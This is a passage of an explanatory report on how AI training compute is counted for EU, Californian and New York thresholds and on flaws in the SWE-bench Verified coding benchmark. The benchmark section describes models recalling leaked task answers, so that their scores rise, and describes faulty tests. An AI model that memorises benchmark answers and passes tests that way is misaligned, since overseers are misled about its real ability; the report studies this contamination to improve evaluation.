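P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 comes from counting the operations for each parameter and token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust its parameters takes about four more. Model A in the annex is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

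6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is below 10^23. Model C has fewer than a sixth as many parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so its total is 1.3 × 10^23 operations. A token counts each time it is used in training. Model G's developer trained it on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

The architecture formula applies to large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, P would have to be the number of parameters active at any one time. If Masley's reading of the GPT-4 leaks is right, counting all the parameters would overstate that model's compute more than sixfold.

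Both formulas count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision (the number of bits used to store each number). Halving the precision typically lets a chip perform about twice as many operations per second, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can roughly double the FLOP count without using more chips or time. Counting this way is simple, but two runs with the same FLOP total can differ considerably in cost and electricity use.

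The two methods can disagree even when nobody makes a mistake. Measured chip activity includes the recomputation of activations, for example, which the rules exclude and the architecture formula doesn't count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended that providers report both estimates, because a large gap would point to an error or a false report, but the Commission lets providers choose one. The study also found that no standard method exists for measuring training compute across different designs and ways of training. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models.

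### The 30 percent margin

A provider may use any method as long as, in its best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers have to make estimates before training is complete. Providers must document their assumptions and uncertainties, and report the figure to two significant digits when they notify the Commission.

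| Reported (× 10^25 FLOP) | Range the margin allows (× 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.91 |
| 0.97 | 0.68 to 1.26 |
| 1.2 | 0.84 to 1.56 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 to 1.95 |

For any estimate between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true value could be on either side of the threshold. If two companies each train a model with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, one might estimate 0.97 × 10^25 beforehand and not notify the Commission, while the other estimates 1.3 × 10^25 and does. Both estimates are within the margin, but only the second company would take on the duties for systemic risk at the start. The first would have to notify later if its monitoring showed that it had crossed the threshold.

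Utilisation is the easiest input to get wrong. The annex lists the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At that speed, 10,000 of them would perform 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, so the model passes the threshold if utilisation is above 39 percent. The Commission assumes 50 percent in its examples, which gives 1.3 × 10^25. The top of Denain and Wu's range for pre-training, 35 percent, gives 0.9 × 10^25. A developer can measure utilisation during the run, but an outsider usually has to guess it.

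### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that are probably below the threshold but it cannot rule out. The list ends with models from mid-2025, so the total must be higher now.

For eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI gives no number but infers from their performance and their developers' resources that they passed the threshold. Of the other 25, six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a 30 percent error could put them below the threshold. Many of the estimates are much rougher than that. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI works backwards from benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 in its tests. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, but the true figure was 0.79 × 10^25.

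Inflection-2.5, from the US company Inflection, is on the list because of a single judgement by Epoch AI. Its developers reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which is 0.84 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But the model outperformed its predecessor, which took 1.0 × 10^25, so Epoch AI assumed that it had used at least as much.

The number also depends on whether one counts models or companies. The 33 models come from 12 developers, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have several. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement in *AI Act Documents*. Twelve developers is within that range, although some of them were never at the frontier, where the drafters thought the duties belonged. The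 number of developers may not stay in that range, since Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

### The argument over raising it

France asked the Commission to update the threshold before the model rules took effect in August 2025 (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). Germany also pushed for a higher threshold. Both governments wanted to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The French company Mistral has two models on Epoch AI's list, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and a threshold of 10^26 would exclude both.

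Some arguments for a higher threshold have nothing to do with national industry. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 because the present threshold catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and the regulator can examine only a limited number of models. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced ones. Of the 25 models with a compute figure on Epoch AI's list, only two are above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

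The same study acknowledges a reason to lower the threshold. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so increasingly capable models can stay below a fixed threshold. Which way the threshold should move depends on whether the aim is to watch the leading models or every model above some level of capability. The Act's definition favours the first aim, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones.

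If the training compute of notable models keeps growing four- to five-fold a year, as it did between 2018 and 2024, a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset only about a year and a half of growth. Erben and colleagues therefore suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the leading models, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. On Epoch AI's list, that would be 4.6 × 10^25 operations, and six of the models with a compute figure would exceed it. However, companies would find it harder to plan around a moving threshold, and the Commission would need reliable figures for the largest run.

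CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, raised the more basic objection that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. It also argued that the Act's reliance on compute departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical approach over another.

Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. The Commission can change the number on its own through a delegated act, but had not committed to doing so at the time. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, postponing many of the rules for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models. As of December 2026, the threshold still appears to be 10^25, and the Commission does not appear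 to have publicly designated any model below it. The Commission now has a panel of 60 independent experts whose work includes classifying models (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026).

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on models on 2 August 2026. Later that month, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with it, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission can restrict or recall a model and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine providers for false, incomplete or misleading answers to requests for information, presumably including answers about training compute.

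## Which computation counts: competing rules for training compute

The Commission's annex is the most detailed official rule for counting training compute. California and New York have enacted shorter definitions, a group of leading AI companies has published its own, and three researchers have proposed a much broader count. These rules can give totals for the same model that differ by a factor of four. Most of the difference comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

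### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025), the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The definition does not mention synthetic data, teacher models, discarded runs or safety work, so developers must decide for themselves whether to count them.

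The definition New York first passed covered distillation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing, or if its developer distilled it from such a model at a computing cost of over $5 million. Only the final training run counted toward the cost, at average US cloud prices.

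Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version of March 2026 dropped the dollar threshold and the distillation clause. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier model in almost the same words as California's law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York's rule for distilled models will never apply to anyone.

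### The companies' rule and the researchers' rule

*Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from an industry body that represents major AI developers, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends leaving out compute spent on discarded versions of a model, because the final model contains no information from them. It also leaves out compute spent on recomputing activations, because this saves memory without adding capability. The brief accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent, whereas the Commission's tolerance is 30 percent. Under its recommendations, a developer that makes several versions of one model above a threshold need only report the best one every six months or so. The brief has no rule for teacher models or synthetic data.

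In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) worry that developers will exploit whatever a rule leaves out. Their first principle is to count everything the developer spends "upstream of the final AI system", including data preparation, teacher models and discarded branches. They exempt open resources and work that only reduces risks to society. The other principles allow reasonable estimates, require itemised reports, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and call for regular updates. Two of the three held fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, and the third worked there.

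| | European Commission | SB 53 and final RAISE Act | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Presumably counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Counts | No rule | No rule | Counts |
| Training the teacher model | Need not count | No rule | No rule | Counts |
| Discarded runs | Need not count | No rule | Does not count | Counts |
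| Recomputed activations | Need not count | No rule | Does not count | Counts |
| Safety work | Testing need not count | No rule | No rule | Exempt if it only reduces risk |
| Open resources | Public synthetic data need not count | No rule | No rule | Exempt, except the developer's own recent releases |

By Casper and colleagues' account, the Commission's draft guidelines counted teacher models, unlike the final version.

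The Forum's case for exclusion is strongest for recomputation. If the total is meant to indicate capability, two developers who train identical models with different amounts of memory should get the same total. The case is weaker for discarded branches, because a developer often learns from a failed branch how to make the next one succeed. But if failed runs count, an unlucky or careless developer gets a higher total for the same model. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases, such as basic research that later feeds into a model, will stay ambiguous under any rule.

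### One invented model under each rule

Suppose a developer uses 9.0 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 0.6 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 0.7 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. The synthetic data comes from a teacher model that the developer trained earlier with 3 × 10^25 operations.

| Rule | What goes into the sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 9.0 + 0.6 + 0.7 | 1.03 × 10^25 |
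| European Commission, if the developer publishes the synthetic data | 9.0 + 0.6 | 0.96 × 10^25 |
| SB 53, RAISE Act or Frontier Model Forum, on a narrow reading | 9.0 + 0.6 | 0.96 × 10^25 |
| Casper and colleagues | 9.0 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 30 | 4.03 × 10^25 |
| Casper and colleagues, if the teacher is another company's open model | 9.0 + 0.6 + 0.7 | 1.03 × 10^25 |

Publishing the data brings the model under the EU's threshold but changes the total by only 7 percent, well within the Commission's margin for error. Counting the teacher model roughly quadruples the total.

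The teacher would exceed the EU threshold. But the Act's duties apply to companies that put a model on the EU market, so they may not cover a teacher that the developer uses only internally. The student, which the public uses, would then be the only model the duties cover, and its training compute would be close to the threshold.

The choice of rule does not matter for this model under California's threshold, since even 4.03 × 10^25 is less than half of 10^26. It would matter if the teacher were larger. If the teacher had taken 2 × 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, New York's first definition would have covered the student as long as the student's final run cost over $5 million. The student's 9.6 × 10^24 operations would cost about $16 million at the cost per operation that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. Under the final text, the student is at about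 a tenth of the threshold.

Developers' own reports vary in similar ways. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model family of that name, follows the Commission's hardware formula and counts a separate block of 32 chips used only to run a model that scored answers during reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026) plots a small model's compute against its rivals'. For its own model, it counts pre-training, distillation and fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, while for one rival it counts only one late stage of training. A note to the chart says that "the training stages counted differ by model", but anyone who copies the chart without the note will be comparing different quantities.

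Generating synthetic data can take more computation than training on it. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained entirely on generated text. Generating the text took 10,804 GPU hours and training took 4,936, including development in both cases. The team published the data set, so under the Commission's rule more than two-thirds of that computation need not count. Neither figure includes the calls to an outside frontier model that wrote examples for the team's own text generators. These models are far too small to reach any threshold, but a large developer could use the same method.

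### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

The best-known example of a narrow count is the dollar cost of training DeepSeek-V3, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
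| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. Beside the figure, the report warns that it covers only the official training of V3, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see whether it matters.)

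The report contains enough detail to estimate how much computation one of those experiments used. To test a method of spreading work evenly among the model's experts, DeepSeek trained two smaller models with it and two without it. The architecture formula, 6 × active parameters × tokens, gives about 1.8 × 10^23 operations for the four runs together and 3.3 × 10^24 for V3's pre-training. Testing this one design choice therefore took between 5 and 6 percent as much computation as the final pre-training run.

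News reports repeated the number without the warning. In late January 2025, after DeepSeek's chatbot became the most popular free application in Apple's US store, Fortune (2025) reported that the company said it had spent only $5.6 million "developing its model", and called this peanuts beside the billions that US technology companies had invested. Another article in Fortune (2025) put the cost at 3 to 5 percent of what OpenAI had reportedly spent to develop its next model. Both articles compared the rental cost of a final training run with a much broader total. Kahn (2025) reported that Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17 percent on 27 January, wiping out nearly $600 billion of its value. DeepSeek's models really were good and cheap to train, so the news was about more than the $5.6 million figure, but that figure was central to it.

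Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the full cost of development. If final training runs made up about 10 to 23 percent of its research computing, as they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, that computing would have cost $25 million to $58 million. This is a rough guess based on three other companies, and it excludes salaries.

Casper and colleagues use V3 as their main example of the distillation loophole. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on text from a version of R1, its reasoning model, but the $5.6 million does not include the cost of training R1. Casper and colleagues argue that leaving out that cost made the project look far cheaper than it was.

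DeepSeek's later disclosures suggest that R1 added only about 5 percent to the cost of training V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training a first version, R1-Zero, took 512 chips about 198 hours, training R1 took the same chips about 80 hours, and creating fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU hours. That comes to about 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, which brings the total with V3 to $5.87 million. The increase is small because R1 is built on V3's base model, which the original figure already includes.

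However, the teacher that wrote V3's training text may have been a different version. The V3 report calls it only "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model", and if it was built on an older base model, pre-training that base model would add to the total. DeepSeek also trained specialist models to generate some of the data and used an older model, V2.5, to write the answers to everyday questions. The cost table has no separate line for any of these models. Still, going by the published numbers, the research and failed ideas that DeepSeek openly left out are probably a larger omission than the teacher.

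Headlines about DeepSeek's R1 also left out the cost of its base model, which makes R1 look about 20 times cheaper. CTV News reported in a headline that DeepSeek's hit model "cost just US$294,000 to train". The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave about $300,000, although the article itself explains that this comes on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

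The assumed price of a GPU hour also affects the estimated cost. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate that V3's training took 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the reported 2.8 million, but puts the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower hourly price. Partly for reasons like these, *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute's models, questions using a single dollar figure and gives the elapsed time instead. Its larger reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, from the start of training to the final evaluation. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $2.75 million, including the time chips spent waiting or testing settings, which a sum of training hours would miss.

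### What a sum of operations misses

Even if everyone agreed on what to count, total training compute could be a poor guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI gives three reasons for this in a post co-written with people from Google DeepMind, whose models are subject to compute thresholds.

Some operations add much more capability than others. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built its reasoning model o1 on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while o1 at its highest setting scored 77 percent. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. The extra training probably took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and Epoch AI argues that the same amount of further pre-training would have changed the scores very little. Both the link between the models and the 10 percent figure are guesses, and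 o1 also gained from thinking for longer on each question.

Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10 to 71 percent on a high-school mathematics competition during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that this stage used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training, but by DeepSeek's own count of GPU hours, it used less than 4 percent as much.

Epoch AI's second objection is that developers now do a lot of computing outside pre-training and post-training. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o, a stronger model, took about 25 percent as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, an unusually high share even among models that rely on such data. Many rules also exclude teacher models and reward models. Epoch AI's own estimates leave out synthetic data too, so its list of 33 models above 10^25 does not quite follow the Commission's rule.

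The third objection is that capability depends on what a model can use after training, such as web search, coding tools and computing time for each answer. A company can add or improve these without increasing the training total.

The final training run of OpenAI's GPT-5 was very likely smaller than GPT-4.5's, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training methods, which let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. It compares a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train with an equally good one that costs $20 million to pre-train and the same amount to post-train. If pre-training the first took 2 × 10^26 operations, pre-training the second would take about 2 × 10^25. California's fixed compute threshold would then make the first a frontier model but not the second, although they could do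 the same things. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next generation to use more compute again, because post-training was growing too fast to stay a small part of the total for long.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V3's training compute as 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as 3.8 × 10^25, more than eleven times as much. The EU's threshold falls between the two, so Llama would be presumed to pose systemic risk, while V3 would be treated that way only if the Commission designated it. But in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 roughly matched Llama on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (88.5 against 88.6 percent), and beat it on GPQA Diamond (59.1 against 51.1) and a set of MATH problems (90.2 against 73.8).

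Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose adjusting the count instead of abandoning it. They would count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 percent of the original training compute, the point at which they found a measurable gain in general performance. For models built with the help of an earlier one, as in distillation, they would allow for up to about a tenfold reduction in training compute.

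Both numbers cause problems. A 15 percent cutoff would have excluded the training that seems to have turned GPT-4o into o1. Multiplying the invented model's 1.03 × 10^25 by ten gives 1.03 × 10^26, which is over California's threshold and two and a half times the compute used to train the student and the teacher together. That could be a fair estimate of the compute needed to reach the same capability from scratch, but it would no longer measure computation a company performed, and an inspector could not check it against a log.

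### Two exemptions and how to stop their abuse

Casper and colleagues would exempt safety work from the count because developers would otherwise have a reason to do less of it. A company just under a threshold might skip a round of safety training that would push it over. Their examples of safety work include filtering images of child abuse out of the training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for threats to national security.

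The same training often makes a model both safer and more useful, so a developer could relabel ordinary fine-tuning as safety work, which critics call safetywashing. The developer of the invented model would need to relabel only 0.4 × 10^24 of its 0.6 × 10^24 operations of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to bring its total from 1.03 × 10^25 to 0.99 × 10^25. The Commission's exemption is harder to abuse because it covers only evaluations and red-teaming, which do not change the model. But it does less to encourage safety training, which presumably counts as fine-tuning.

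Casper and colleagues exempt open resources because records of how other people made them are often poor, and because anyone can download them, so no threshold can take away the capability they provide. But a developer could exploit this exemption by releasing its own half-finished model, then building on it and counting only the later work. They therefore suggest that regulators still count anything the developer released in, for example, the six months before the project began. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that one partner cannot avoid the count by publishing a base model for the other to finish. A developer could still get around these rules by waiting seven months, or by cooperating with another company without a formal agreement.

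To police these exemptions, they propose itemised reports in which the developer would describe the purpose of each activity, explain any use of open resources or claim to the safety exemption, justify its estimates and show the calculation. A regulator could then ask why an item was missing or recalculate the total under another rule. DeepSeek's table for V3, which lists three stages and a price, is a simpler version of such a report, and outsiders can redo the sum only because the table exists. The researchers acknowledge that itemised reports would be a burden and would put sensitive information in regulators' hands.

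Their other safeguard is to let either cost or compute trigger the rules, because a developer can often trade one for the other. Machine-generated text takes a lot of computing but is cheap, while text written by people is expensive but takes no computing. If the invented model's developer paid people to write its extra text, the model's compute would fall below the EU's compute threshold, and only a cost threshold could bring it under the rules.

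New York's first definition instead required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, 10^26 operations cost about $170 million. If the price of computing halved, the same run would cost $85 million and fall outside the law. A rule that requires both conditions covers fewer models as chips get cheaper, an effect that some lawmakers may want but that is easy to overlook.

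### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms but reply that a threshold does not have to rank models. Epoch AI suggests that a threshold could identify which models deserve a closer look. Pistillo and Villalobos describe thresholds as a way of "pre-selecting" potentially dangerous models. The Frontier Model Forum would use compute as one of several triggers for direct tests of capability until better measures are ready.

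Compute has practical advantages as a threshold for deciding which models a rule covers. A company plans its computing budget before it trains a model, so it can know early whether a rule will apply. Benchmark scores are available only after training, and developers can influence them by choosing how to test. Compute also leaves evidence that others can check, such as chip orders, cloud bills and electricity use. A compute threshold also spares small developers from testing that their models are unlikely to need.

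A compute threshold used as a first filter can tolerate some false alarms, because a closer look will clear the harmless models. Missing a dangerous model is worse, since nobody may look at it again. Distillation and post-training that uses little compute matter so much to this debate because they lead to such misses. Counting more of the computation would fix some of them, such as a student model distilled from a very large teacher. It would not help with GPT-5, whose total is lower because the new methods are more efficient. A lower threshold would catch such models, but also many weaker ones.

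Broader counting also makes the total harder to check. Anyone who knows the number of active parameters and training tokens can estimate a model's pre-training compute with a short calculation. Estimating the compute for its teacher models, discarded branches and generated data requires the developer's records. Regulators who choose the broader rule therefore need itemised reports and the power to audit them.

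By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. Under AGORA's text of the law, it must weigh how early a company can know that the rules apply, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those criteria favour a plain count of operations over a more complete one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that any update now needs a vote of the Legislature, because lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would have let the attorney general rewrite the definitions.

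## SWE-bench Verified: leaked answers and faulty tests

A compute threshold can at best pick out models for a closer look, which usually involves benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The best-known benchmark for AI that writes software is SWE-bench Verified, and its headline figure is the percentage of its 500 programming tasks that a model solves. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that some of the answers were in models' training data and that some of the tests reject correct work. Leaked answers raise a score and over-strict tests lower it, so each problem partly hides the other.

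### How a task works

Each task begins with an issue, which is a bug report or request filed on the code-sharing site GitHub, about one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, or change to the code. Software then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model cannot see. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group passed on the old code and should still pass, which catches patches that break something else. The model solves the task only if every test passes, and no person reads the patch.

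The benchmark reuses the tests that the projects' programmers added or changed when they originally fixed these problems. The programmers' fix for each problem, known as the gold patch, is the reference solution.

The original SWE-bench (2023) had 2,294 tasks, some with vague issue descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaner subset of 500 tasks, chosen from 1,699 that software developers had checked, with three developers checking each task.

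SWE-bench Verified scores cover a narrow kind of work, mostly small fixes to a few famous projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, reports that the developers expected an engineer who knew the code to finish 39 percent of the tasks within 15 minutes and another 52 percent within an hour. Nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

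Those projects also made it hard to avoid contamination, meaning that a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. AI developers train on public code, and each fix appears in every later version of its project and in release notes and discussions. The original set dates from October 2023, and half of the issues in Verified are from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain thought it safe to assume that all current and future models were probably trained on the code, its later changes and even the issues.

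### The audit of 138 tasks

In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, more slowly than before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked every problem they found. They judged at least 59.4 percent of these tasks so flawed that even the best model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

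| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand details the issue does not mention | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Wide tests, which check features the issue does not ask for | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other flaws | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

In one task with a narrow test, the test imports a function called "get_annotation". That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that gives the function a different name fails. In another task, with a wide test, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The issue describes one of them, but the tests check all three.

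The 59.4 percent is a share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, though it is easy to misquote as a share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so broken tasks were bound to be common among them. At least 16.4 percent of all 500 tasks are broken. The share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362, although a task that o3 solves reliably is unlikely to have tests that reject correct fixes.

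Brand and Denain had reached a lower figure eight months earlier. They found 85 tasks that none of the five leading entries had solved, checked 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gives about 6 percent of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two entries had solved gives 10 percent. They judged strictly to get an upper bound, yet OpenAI's minimum is above it. OpenAI started with more tasks and used more reviewers, but it also found flaws in a larger share of the tasks it checked. Neither OpenAI nor Brand and Denain explain that difference. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives the estimate of 5 to 10 percent, beside a label that now reads "Flawed".

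### Scores above the ceiling

If 82 of the 500 tasks are impossible, a model that passes none of them can score at most 83.6 percent. The best score in February 2026 was less than three points below that maximum. But Anthropic reported 93.9 percent, or about 470 tasks, for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Even if the model solved all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed about 52 of the 82 flawed ones.

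There are three ways this could happen. The model may have seen the answer, it may have guessed the unstated requirement from the project's habits, or the auditors may have been wrong to think the task nearly impossible. OpenAI found evidence of the first in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them requires a new parameter called "edit_only", which the issue does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. (A person who knew Django well might have remembered that too.)

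Thirty-one tasks account for 6.2 points. The best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, a gain of 30 tasks. Those 30 need not be among the 31, since earlier models probably passed some flawed tasks too, but recalling answers to flawed tasks could alone produce a rise of that size.

Leaked answers and faulty tests can together make a score too high or too low. Suppose a model with no leaked answers could fix 410 of the 500 problems, 350 among the sound tasks and 60 among the flawed ones, so that fair tests would give it 82 percent. If the flawed tests reject all 60 of its good fixes, it scores 70 percent. If leaked answers then let it pass 40 more tasks, it scores 78 percent, which is too low. If they let it pass 80 more, it scores 86 percent, which is too high. Outsiders don't know how many good fixes were rejected or how many extra passes came from leaked answers for any commercial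 model, so they cannot correct the published score or even tell whether it is too high or too low.

### Searching for the text and prompting for recall

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the benchmark's text. For most commercial models, only the developer can do this. An exact search also misses paraphrases and translations, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) studies this problem for Arabic.

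Finding the text also does not show that the model learned it. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched the public training data of OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute, for passages from 500 mathematics problems. Of the 346 problems long enough to test, 183 had a 15-word passage in the data. Yet its successor, Olmo 3, was no more accurate at completing the text of problems that appeared in a large public collection of web pages. It came close to the original wording for 1 of 28 such problems, compared with 16 of 163 problems that appeared in neither that collection nor OLMo 2's training data. This is weak evidence, because Olmo 3's own data could not be searched and its developers had removed benchmark problems from part of it.

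The second method is to prompt the model to repeat what it has seen. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task in Verified for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the issue, the gold patch and the tests, and tried to get the other models to produce details that its prompts had not revealed. One judge model rated the replies, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much.

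All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given a fragment of one issue, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact condition the fix added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function for another task and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to reproduce details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers. OpenAI published these examples without saying how many tasks each model could reproduce. Its conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is stronger than three examples can support.

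Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, counted the tasks that models could recall. They revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, and human experts checked whether its replies contained details it had not yet received. Each of the four models they tested showed clear signs of recall on more than 65 percent of the tasks, but this includes naming the right file or function. For recall of the patch itself or the tests, they report more than 18 percent. Either figure could be presented as the share of leaked tasks.

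*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models correctly named file paths up to 76 percent of the time for projects in the benchmark and up to 53 percent of the time for projects outside it. The 76 percent figure probably includes some good guesses, since a programmer can often work out which file a bug is in.

Anand measured how often a common recall test gives the wrong answer. The tester shows a model the first part of a problem and checks whether it completes the rest word for word. Anand tried this on seven models, using competition problems from 2026 that were newer than any of the models. The models completed none of the problems exactly when shown 60 percent of the text, but 6.2 percent when shown 80 percent, often because only a stock ending such as "Find m+n" remained.

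The test can also miss contamination. An earlier study gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the first 60 percent of each of the 500 older problems, and the model completed 54.6 percent of them exactly. A model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from it completed only 2.6 percent. Fine-tuning may have removed the ability to recite the problems but not the advantage of having seen them. Anand regards this result as consistent with contamination that the test missed, not as proof of it.

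### Rewriting the tasks and comparing dates

Recall tests show what a model can repeat, but not how much that helps its score. One way to measure this is to give the model new questions of equal difficulty and see whether its score drops. But equal difficulty is hard to establish, so a drop may only mean that the new questions are harder.

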